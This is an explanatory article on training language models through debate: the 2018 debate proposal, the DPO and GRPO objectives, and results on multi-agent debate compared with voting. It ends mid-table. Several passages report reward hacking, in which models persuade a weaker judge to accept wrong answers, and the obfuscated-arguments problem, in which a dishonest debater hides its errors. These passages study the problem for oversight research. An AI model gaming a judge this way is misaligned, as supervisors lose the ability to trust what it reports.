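# Debate-based training of language models: reasoning, argument and persuasion

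## What it means to train a language model by debate

Debate-based training is a family of methods in which copies of a language model exchange answers and arguments, and developers use the exchange to change how the model reasons or argues. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them. A debate therefore counts as training only if something it produces, such as a transcript, an agreed answer or a verdict, is used to adjust the parameters.

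The word "debate" covers two different procedures. In cooperative debate, often called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, as in the prompting experiments in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). No copy gains from another's mistake, and the hope is that they will agree. In adversarial debate, two players with opposed rewards try to convince a judge, who may be a person or another model. Typically a proposer gives an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether to accept it; some papers call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) samples the judge's verdict eight times per debate. If six verdicts favour the proposer,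 the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

Cooperative debate is mostly a way to help models answer more questions correctly, while most work on adversarial debate belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check without help.

Either kind of debate can be used in three ways. A developer can prompt copies of a model to debate when a user asks a question, which leaves the parameters unchanged but requires several rounds of extra text for every question. The developer can also collect the output of debates and use it for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data. Du and colleagues suggested this as a self-improvement loop. Finally, debates can run inside reinforcement learning, where their outcomes become rewards. Evidence about one of these uses does not automatically apply to the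 others. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate by prompting alone and treated the results as a proxy, because in theory debate gives accurate supervision only after the debaters have been trained to convergence.

### The 2018 proposal

That theory comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, and from the start it concerned training. The paper addressed the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks for a model to imitate, and they can judge some tasks they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. But other answers have flaws that a person would miss. A second model could point out a flaw, but it might be mistaken, and somebody would then have to point out that mistake, and so on.

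Their game lets two models follow this regress until they reach something a person can assess. Both players see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the player who said the most useful true thing. Each player maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

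Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The players follow one line of argument down to a claim the judge can settle, rather than listing the merits of every destination. A player who abandons that line loses, as Alice would if she switched to Hawaii. One short line can represent the whole tree of possible arguments only if both players are strong enough to pick the best reply at every turn.

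Self-play is supposed to produce strong debaters. The model debates copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and the debates get harder at about the right pace. Irving and colleagues had in mind AlphaZero, which learned Go this way. A novice cannot tell whether a single AlphaZero move is good, but can let two copies play the game out and count the score.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat this as an empirical question and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The rules don't force either player to lie, because players choose their own answers. Many later experiments instead assign one player the wrong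 answer to defend.

The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle problems in the class NP by inspecting a single player's answer. If two perfect players debate for enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most researchers think is much larger.

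Irving and colleagues did not expect trained models to get that far, and they listed reasons why debate might fail with real judges. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may not follow a technical dispute even when the players have narrowed it to one inference. Later researchers identified the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest player builds a case so complex that an honest opponent cannot locate the error.

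Debate is used here to train a model, and users don't need to run a debate to get an answer. Irving and colleagues wrote that after training the system can stop once the players have stated their answers. The statements, the critic and the judge are there to produce a reward during training, and the user gets an ordinary answer from a model that training may have made more honest. The most direct test of such a model is therefore the quality of its answers when no debate is running.

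Language models in 2018 were too weak to test debate in words, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, so the three researchers tried a simplified version with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels chosen at random. It got 59.4% right from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Then two players who could see the whole image each committed to a label, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The player whose label the judge scored higher won. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

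Much of that gain depends on the liar having to commit to one wrong digit. Once the liar has claimed that a 5 is an 8, the honest player needs to reveal only pixels that distinguish a 5 from an 8. In a harder version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, averaged over who moved first. When the honest player had to go first with only four pixels, it was 51.0%, hardly better than with random pixels. The lies that worked under commitment were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

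The experiment is weaker evidence for debate *training* than its fame might suggest. Only the judge was trained, while the players chose their pixels by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. The result therefore applies to near-perfect play and doesn't show whether training would produce players that good. The dishonest player could also select misleading pixels but could not invent evidence, as players who write sentences can.

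### From a debate to new parameters

Experiments with language models need some way to turn an exchange into changed parameters, and three methods recur.

The simplest way to train a model on debates is imitation fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The developer gives the model a prompt and a target response, and the training loss for each token of the response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Lowering the loss makes the response more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers use the same loss in pretraining, the first long phase of training on general text, except that in fine-tuning they mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce responses and not users' questions. The targets could be the answers that cooperative debates settled on, or whole critiques. The loss is computed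 the same way for every token in a target, whether the token belongs to a decisive step in the argument or a habitual turn of phrase, so the developer has to do any selection beforehand by choosing which debates to keep.

Preference training uses pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. The most common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In words, the loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to where it started, by more than it raises the probability of the other one. For a single pair the formula is

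$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other response. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has so far multiplied the probability of a response $y$. The term $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

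At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the other, the loss drops to about 0.63. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order produce the largest updates. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor. In a debate, the judge's verdict can supply the label, with the winning speech as $y_w$ and the losing speech as $y_l$, so any systematic error by the judge enters the training data.

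DPO normally works from a fixed collection of pairs. In reinforcement learning the model writes fresh responses throughout training, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the sort that scored well. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For every question the model writes a group of responses. Each response then gets an advantage, meaning a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

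$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two rewarded responses and lowers it for every token in the other two. Other terms in the method limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference model.

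If all four responses had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the question. If only one had earned the reward, its advantage would be about +1.73, and each of the others would have an advantage of about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which Lambert describes as a bias. A variant drops the division, but this weakens the signal from hard questions on which only one attempt succeeded. In adversarial debate, a group can consist of several proposals for one question or several critiques of one proposal.

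The advantage applies to the whole response, so when a model reaches a right answer through a bad argument, training reinforces the bad argument too. This is one reason higher scores after training are not sufficient evidence of better reasoning.

### Where the reward comes from

A verifiable reward comes from an answer key or fixed rules. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks each response and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise. A judge-based reward comes from a language model's verdict, and researchers also call training with such rewards "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". A judge can score work that has no answer key, such as summaries of long documents or open-ended research, but it can also be wrong in ways that a model can learn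 to exploit.

Kenton and colleagues remark in the 2026 paper that anyone who had correct labels would train on them directly. Adversarial debate is meant for cases without labels. Their experiments still use mathematics problems, because they need an answer key to measure whether the judge was right. They don't use the key in debate training.

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. If a judge tends to believe confident solutions, a model can get more reward by sounding confident. Kenton and colleagues found in the 2026 experiments that when a single model argued before a weaker judge without a critic, its reward kept rising while the correctness of its answers and the quality of the verdicts declined. A critic is supposed to expose such tricks so that they no longer increase the model's reward. But the same judge also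 rewards the critic, which may find tricks of its own.

To follow what happens in such a run, one has to keep two measurements apart. Answer accuracy is how often the model's own answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. They can move in opposite directions, as in these invented figures for a model answering 100 questions:

| | Before training | After training |
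|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 55 | 68 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 30 | 5 |
| **Answer accuracy** | 60% | 70% |
| **Judge accuracy** | 85% | 73% |
| **Share accepted (the model's reward)** | 65% | 93% |

The model has become better at answering the questions and also better at persuading the judge to accept wrong answers. The reward does not distinguish between these improvements. Of the 28 additional acceptances, 13 are of correct answers and 15 are of wrong ones. With a slightly different mixture, answer accuracy would have fallen as well. Conversely, if the model's mistakes became cruder and more frequent, judge accuracy could climb towards 100% while the answers got worse.

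A judge can also achieve high raw accuracy without judging anything. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all scores 90%. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation coefficient in the 2026 paper. It accounts for all four combinations of verdict and truth, and is near zero when the verdicts carry no information. For the figures above, it falls from 0.68 to 0.25, while accuracy falls only from 85% to 73%.

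An experiment's design determines which accuracy it can report. If the experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend, those answers don't show what the debaters would have said unprompted, so judge accuracy is the natural measure. That measure needs a baseline, because a judge who knows little about a question might do better after hearing from any well-informed party, even one without an opponent.

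The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge alone. It comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where the experts were mostly student debaters arguing about short stories that the judge could not read. The consultant defended an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, with an adviser who is persuasive but not reliably honest. This baseline is not hard to beat, because the judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues conceded in their 2024 paper that it is probably weak. They added open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it defends, as a model in ordinary use would.

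Debate also gives the judge two cases to compare, which might help even if neither side answered the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses double consultancy to separate this effect from that of refutation. In double consultancy, the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side, but neither speaker has seen what the other wrote. Any advantage debate has over this setup has to come from refutation.

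## Copies of a model prompted to debate, compared with a plain vote

Most research on cooperative debate follows the method that Du and colleagues tried in 2023 with the model then behind ChatGPT. They mainly used three copies of the model and two rounds of debate, and they prompted each copy to treat the others' full answers as additional information.

One example problem is to count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counts 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Another sets up the wrong equation, tries some numbers and answers 225. After reading the first solution, it adopts the count of 140 rubies but still miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it answers 595.

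Du and colleagues found that a single copy evaluated arithmetic expressions with six numbers correctly 67.0% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among three copies and 81.8% for a debate. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. They used only 100 GSM8K problems, so each of those scores has a standard error of about four points, and debate's lead over the vote could easily be due to chance. Its larger lead on arithmetic is less likely to be due to chance.

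Debate also beat a single answer on factual tasks, raising accuracy from 66.0% to 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Du and colleagues left the vote out of both comparisons, saying that individual responses were hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but votes on multiple-choice questions are easy to count.

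In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote among the opening answers could hardly have done. In others, the copies converged on a wrong answer, and each confidently affirmed that it was correct and that the others agreed. Du and colleagues found the copies rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Copies prompted to hold on to their own solutions for longer agreed more slowly but gave better final answers.

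The proposal to train the original model on its debates is attractive only if debate produces better answers than a simpler method would with the same effort.

### Nine answers without a debate

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that the original comparison was uneven, because three copies that answer once and then revise twice produce nine answers, while the vote had only three. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts and model version on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and gave the vote as many answers as the debate. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

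| Answers per problem | Debate among three copies | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

Debate still scores slightly higher than a three-answer vote, as it did for Du and colleagues. But when both methods use nine answers, the vote scores more than five points higher, and the second round of debate adds no improvement. If anything, comparing by number of answers favors debate, because it leaves out the computation each copy uses to read its peers' solutions before revising.

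Other experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest why the revisions help so little. They asked GPT-3.5 to review and improve its own answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. When they used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 89.7%. The model could often improve a wrong answer, but it could not tell which answers were wrong. A copy in a debate must also decide whether to revise its answer, with its peers' answers as extra evidence.

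Models that write out long reasoning before they answer change their answers less often. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of the small open model Qwen3-8B changed its answers only 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, against 42% to 90% for ordinary models of similar size. On one test, debate raised its accuracy from 85.0% to 90.0% but used 14.6 times as many tokens. The group also lost some correct answers during the debate, as the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 93% to 91%. That share rose to 94% when the copies revised their answers in isolation.

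### Instructions to agree or disagree

If copies of a model agree too readily, one remedy is to prompt them to argue. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) gave one copy the affirmative side and told a second to disagree with it. A third copy acted as judge and could end the debate once it accepted an answer. The roles resemble those of adversarial debate, but the copies oppose each other only because of their prompts, since neither side is rewarded for winning.

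Liang and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote on 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3, and the question asks for her average speed. The tempting answer is 2, but she spends three times as long going up as coming down, so the average is 1.5. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% of the puzzles alone, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. Voting is poorly suited to puzzles like these because if most samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

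An assigned opponent helps when the first answer is usually wrong but does harm when it is usually right. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate methods with other ways of prompting GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. They found that the set-up from Liang and colleagues did worse on average than the first speaker's opening answer alone. No debate method reliably beat voting or other methods without debate.

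They then added one line to the prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, this improved Liang and colleagues' method by about 15%. With X set to 90, that method went from worst to best on the larger medical dataset, ahead of majority voting. The same line improved Du and colleagues' method by about 5% and barely changed the results of a third debate method. On the counter-intuitive puzzles, more agreement worsened performance.

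Smit and colleagues concluded that debate may not be inherently worse than other methods, only harder to tune. That is fair, but it is of little use to someone with a new kind of question. They chose the 90% setting using questions from the same exam as their headline result. The setting carried over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but not well to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. When they picked each method's settings using other datasets, most debate methods scored below single-copy prompting on the non-medical tests.

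Researchers have also tried only a few of the possible designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that the field had settled on one pattern, in which every copy reads every other copy's exact words and a final vote decides the answer. It attributes this to convention rather than systematic comparison. Most negative results on debate therefore come from tests of this pattern.

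### Why an exchange can leave expected accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of discussion and voting, which are usually combined, by taking one vote before any discussion and another after it. The study used five copies of a model, seven benchmarks and three patterns of communication. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, the vote before discussion 76.9%, and the best debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote before discussion needed five answers per question, and even the shortest debates needed two further rounds.

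The simple arithmetic benchmark strongly affects these averages. On it, Qwen's vote scored 99%, while the debate format that did best overall scored 76%, below the 81% of a single copy. Du and colleagues saw the reverse on a very similar task. Without arithmetic, Qwen's vote and that debate format tie at about 73%, while Llama's vote still leads debate by about two points. It is therefore safer to conclude that discussion added little to the vote than that it generally did harm.

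Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A copy assigns a weight to each and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. If the weights are 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, the copy is right with probability 2/3. Each time it receives another copy's answer, it adds 1 to the weight of that answer.

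Now let it hear one peer that is equally reliable. With probability 2/3 the peer gives the right answer, the weights become (3, 1), and the copy's belief in the right answer rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 the peer gives the wrong answer, the weights become (2, 2), and the belief falls to 1/2. On average it is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{6}=\frac{2}{3}$$

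which is where it began. The same holds for other weights. Let the right answer have weight $a$ out of a total of $n$, so that the copy is right with probability $p = a/n$, and let the peer be right with probability $q$. The expected change in belief is

$$\frac{a+q}{n+1}-\frac{a}{n}=\frac{q-p}{n+1}$$

The expected change in the listener's accuracy is zero when the peer is as reliable as the listener. A better peer raises the listener's expected accuracy and a worse one lowers it. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected change is zero for any number of possible answers and peers, provided that the peers' average belief in the right answer equals the listener's. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

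Voting benefits when the copies make mistakes independently. Three independent copies that are each right with probability 2/3 produce a correct majority with probability 20/27, or 74.1%. Suppose they then hold one round of debate in which each copy counts all three answers. Each copy is still right 2/3 of the time, but a vote taken after the round is correct only 72.4% of the time. All the copies have now seen the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and the vote corrects fewer of their errors.

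The theorem depends on assumptions that real models may break:

- A peer's answer counts as one vote however good or bad the argument for it is. If models can recognise a sound derivation, right answers will persuade more often than wrong ones, and expected accuracy will rise.
- The peers are on average as reliable as the listener. This is natural for copies of one model with the same prompt, but not for a mixture of models.
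- Copies add up what they hear in fixed proportion. Real models may give way to a majority too readily. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that copies that seek consensus filter out informative disagreement.
- Answers come from a fixed list and arrive whole, so one copy cannot repair a step in another's half-finished solution.

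Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly flat from round to round. That fits the theorem, but it would also fit if good arguments raised accuracy about as much as conformity lowered it.

Debate raises accuracy only if something favours the right answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that copies can achieve this by reporting how confident they are and weighing one another's answers accordingly, as long as more confident answers are more likely to be right. In their analysis, more varied opening answers improve only the starting point. Training could also favour the right answer if it taught critics to overturn wrong answers more often than right ones.

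Choi and colleagues tried simpler ways to steer debates toward correct answers. Using the answer key to stop any copy that reached the right answer from changing it raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. The key isn't available in practice, so they also had copies adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised the average for two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% from voting on the initial answers.

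### Teams that learn how to divide the work

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, drop several of these assumptions. Their main team combines three different models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They replace the fixed recipe with written strategies that the team develops from experience. A strategy specifies a series of discussion phases, which models take part in each, what role each model plays and which ones see the results. In one strategy, all three models list their derivations, then o3-mini and Claude recheck the disputed steps without DeepSeek.

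Learning here is a search for better instructions, using 15 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The models' parameters never change. The team starts with an ordinary debate. Then o3-mini reads the transcripts and results and proposes changes to the strategy, and the team tries each new version on the same problem. Versions that solve it go on to five other training problems, which show whether they work more generally. A separate check rejects any strategy that contains answers or facts specific to one problem. Pappu and colleagues keep ten strategies that complement one another and freeze them. On a new problem, the team runs all ten, each run produces a short written solution, and o3-mini picks the best-supported one.

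They tested the frozen strategies on five sets of mathematics and physics problems and compared the average accuracy with several alternatives.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote among the three different models | 47.3% |
| Strongest single model | 48.8% |
| Ordinary debate among the three models | 52.7% |
| Majority vote over ten answers from the strongest model | 55.4% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies | 56.0% |
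| o3-mini alone, playing every role with matched compute | 58.7% |
| Mixed team using the learned strategies | 66.7% |

The mixed team beat the strongest single model by 17.9 points and o3-mini with matched compute by 8.0. It also beat a hypothetical selector that would score 59.0% by picking a correct answer whenever any of the three models, working alone, gave one. Pappu and colleagues take this as evidence that the discussion created solutions that no member had. On one problem, all three models began with wrong answers. o3-mini had the right method but counted five prime factors of a certain kind instead of six. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team reached the right answer, 3,840. This example is convincing, but the average is less clear-cut because the team had ten attempts at each problem, while the selector chose among single attempts. Some of the difference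 may come from the extra tries.

The results for three copies of o3-mini matter most for debate-based training, which usually uses copies of one model. The copies followed the same learned strategies and scored 56.0%, a little below one o3-mini playing all the roles. Dividing the work well seems to help a single model, but giving the roles to separate copies added nothing here. The large gain appeared only when the models differed, as the formula above predicts if each model is more reliable than the others on some steps.

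A second team, of other models, gained much less on science, general knowledge and logic questions. It averaged 72.8%, against 72.1% for its strongest model with matched compute. At least one of the team's ten candidate solutions was right on 87.9% of the questions, so it often failed to choose a correct solution it had produced.

Pappu and colleagues therefore asked whether gains depend on how easily one can recognise correct reasoning. They showed ten outside models pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Ranking the eight benchmarks by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the team improved on its strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). The outside models, mostly small or old, chose correctly 69% of the time on AIME 2026, but only 42% to 56% of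 the time on the other seven benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation therefore depends largely on small differences among eight data points. It supports the idea that debate helps where good arguments are easy to tell from bad ones, but doesn't establish it. Pappu and colleagues leave a direct test to future work.

They also return to Du and colleagues' 2023 proposal and suggest distilling a team's successful reasoning into its individual members. Each model in a mixed team could then learn something that its own copies would not have supplied.

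## Fine-tuning on what debates produce

Pappu and colleagues suggest distilling a team's reasoning into its members, which requires a developer to decide which reasoning to keep. The choice is easy with an answer key, but when there is none, most experiments on cooperative debate treat the final majority vote of the model's copies as the correct answer. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the responses that reached that answer, sometimes contrasting them with the responses that did not.

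This can work when voting corrects the copies' independent errors. If each of three copies is right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and training on it pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. Training on majority answers therefore makes a model more consistent on both kinds of question but more accurate only on the first kind. Its average accuracy rises if more of the questions are of the first kind.

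### Training generators and critics separately

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) carried out the self-improvement loop that Du and colleagues had proposed in 2023. They were concerned about variety, because answers at the end of a debate tend to resemble one another in style and method, and a single model that trains repeatedly on such similar answers soon stops improving.

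Their remedy is to train a group of models that start out identical and then diverge. Three generators write the opening answers, and three critics write the revised answers in later rounds. Each model has its own training data:

- A generator learns from its own opening answers, but only those that match the final majority.
- A critic learns from sequences of answers that end with the majority answer. In some the opening answer was already the same, and in others it was different. The developer sets the proportion of each, so that the critic sees enough examples of a successful correction.

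Subramaniam and colleagues used 500 questions for training and another 500 for testing. On the easier levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, five rounds of debate and fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-3 from 58.8% to 66.0%, and that of Mistral 7B from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained on debate results peaked after one round and then got worse. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

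Subramaniam and colleagues also report that one round of their method beat STaR, an earlier method that uses an answer key to select solutions for training. But their trained system still answers every question by debate, using the generators, the critics and a vote, so these scores don't measure how well any one model would do alone.

### One student trained on the team's answer

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model that could answer without a debate. They began by improving the debates, in which copies of a model often dropped a correct answer for a peer's confident but wrong one, or favoured whichever explanation was longer. They prompted each copy to consider why its answer might be wrong, to find a flaw in two peers' reasoning, and to change its answer only if it could add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K,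 this cut the rate at which copies gave in to a wrong peer from 0.28 to 0.13. The copies debate until they all agree, or vote if they still disagree after five rounds.

The student then trains with GRPO. Its reward for a response is

$$r = 2\,[\text{answer matches the team's}] + 0.5\,[\text{format is correct}] + 0.5\,e^{-\text{length}/120}$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and length is in tokens. This reward does not depend on the arguments in the debate. The debate supplies an answer, and the student has to find its own way to it.

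Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus after one round of training. Answering alone, they also scored 2.4 points higher than three untrained copies in a debate. Srivastava and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K and tested them on other benchmarks. The average gain was largest on GSM-Plus, the benchmark most like the training questions, at 5.1 points. It was 2.5 points on the harder of two sets of school science questions, and 1.7 on both the easier set and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The smallest model lost 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA. The abstract describes a gain of 5.8% "on all other benchmarks", but the body of the paper gives that figure only for GSM-Plus.

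A second round of debate and training added little, and the smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus.

The main experiments don't include a student trained the same way on answers from a plain vote, so they can't show how much the debate contributed. One result suggests that the answers mattered more than the exchange. Srivastava and colleagues trained three students only on questions that the copies had disagreed on and then debated. These students scored an average of 4.4 points lower than when their training also included questions that the copies had agreed on immediately. Some of that difference may come from having fewer examples.

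### MACA: learning from the majority and the minority

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of using majority answers as labels. The work came mainly from Meta and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its method is called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, or MACA.

Three copies of a small model answer a question in one round and revise their answers in a second. The most common second-round answer becomes the label. Second-round responses that give this answer are called majority traces, and the rest are minority traces. The training prompt contains the question and the peers' first-round responses, so the model is also trained to respond to other copies.

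Samanta and colleagues compared four ways of training on this material:

- Imitation fine-tuning raises the probability of the majority traces and ignores the minority.
- GRPO has the model write new responses and gives a reward of 1 for each that matches the stored majority answer.
- DPO pairs each majority trace with each minority trace for the same question, and treats the majority trace as the better one.
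- KTO, a relative of DPO, uses single responses with a label of good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

They used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of maths questions, training on 1,500 questions from each set and testing on 500. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set, a single copy answered 32.7% of questions correctly before training. After training, it scored 31.8% with imitation, 38.6% with GRPO, 44.2% with KTO and 46.6% with DPO. Imitating the majority's responses did not help on average, but contrasting them with the minority's did. Srivastava and colleagues also found imitation the least effective, but in their tests GRPO beat DPO by about five points on each of three models. The best objective seems to depend on the set-up.

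These are the results for DPO, in percent. A debate score is the accuracy of the final vote.

| Model and test | One copy, before | One copy, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 23.5 | 32.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 43.9 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 5.0 | 20.9 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 71.7 |
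| Llama-3B, MathQA | 23.9 | 45.0 | 21.6 | 63.1 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 84.7 |
| Phi-4B, MathQA | 34.9 | 33.9 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 46.0 | 32.8 | 59.7 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama-8B, MathQA | 29.7 | 51.2 | 44.6 | 69.3 |
| **Average** | **32.7** | **46.6** | **46.4** | **59.2** |

On average, one trained copy answering alone did as well as three untrained copies in a debate, without having to debate every question. The trained copies also gained about as much from a further debate as the untrained ones had. The benefit was uneven, however, and Phi-4B improved only on GSM8K when answering alone.

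### What the exchange added

A plain vote can also supply labels. Two earlier methods train a model on the majority answer among independent answers: TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which uses GRPO, and ScPO (self-consistency preference optimization), which uses DPO. Samanta and colleagues ran close versions of both on the first-round votes, cast before the copies had read one another's work. The table gives the accuracy of one copy alone, averaged over the four models.

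| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 60.9% |
| First-round vote with GRPO (like TTRL) | 40.6% | 59.2% |
| First-round vote with DPO (like ScPO) | 33.7% | 69.9% |
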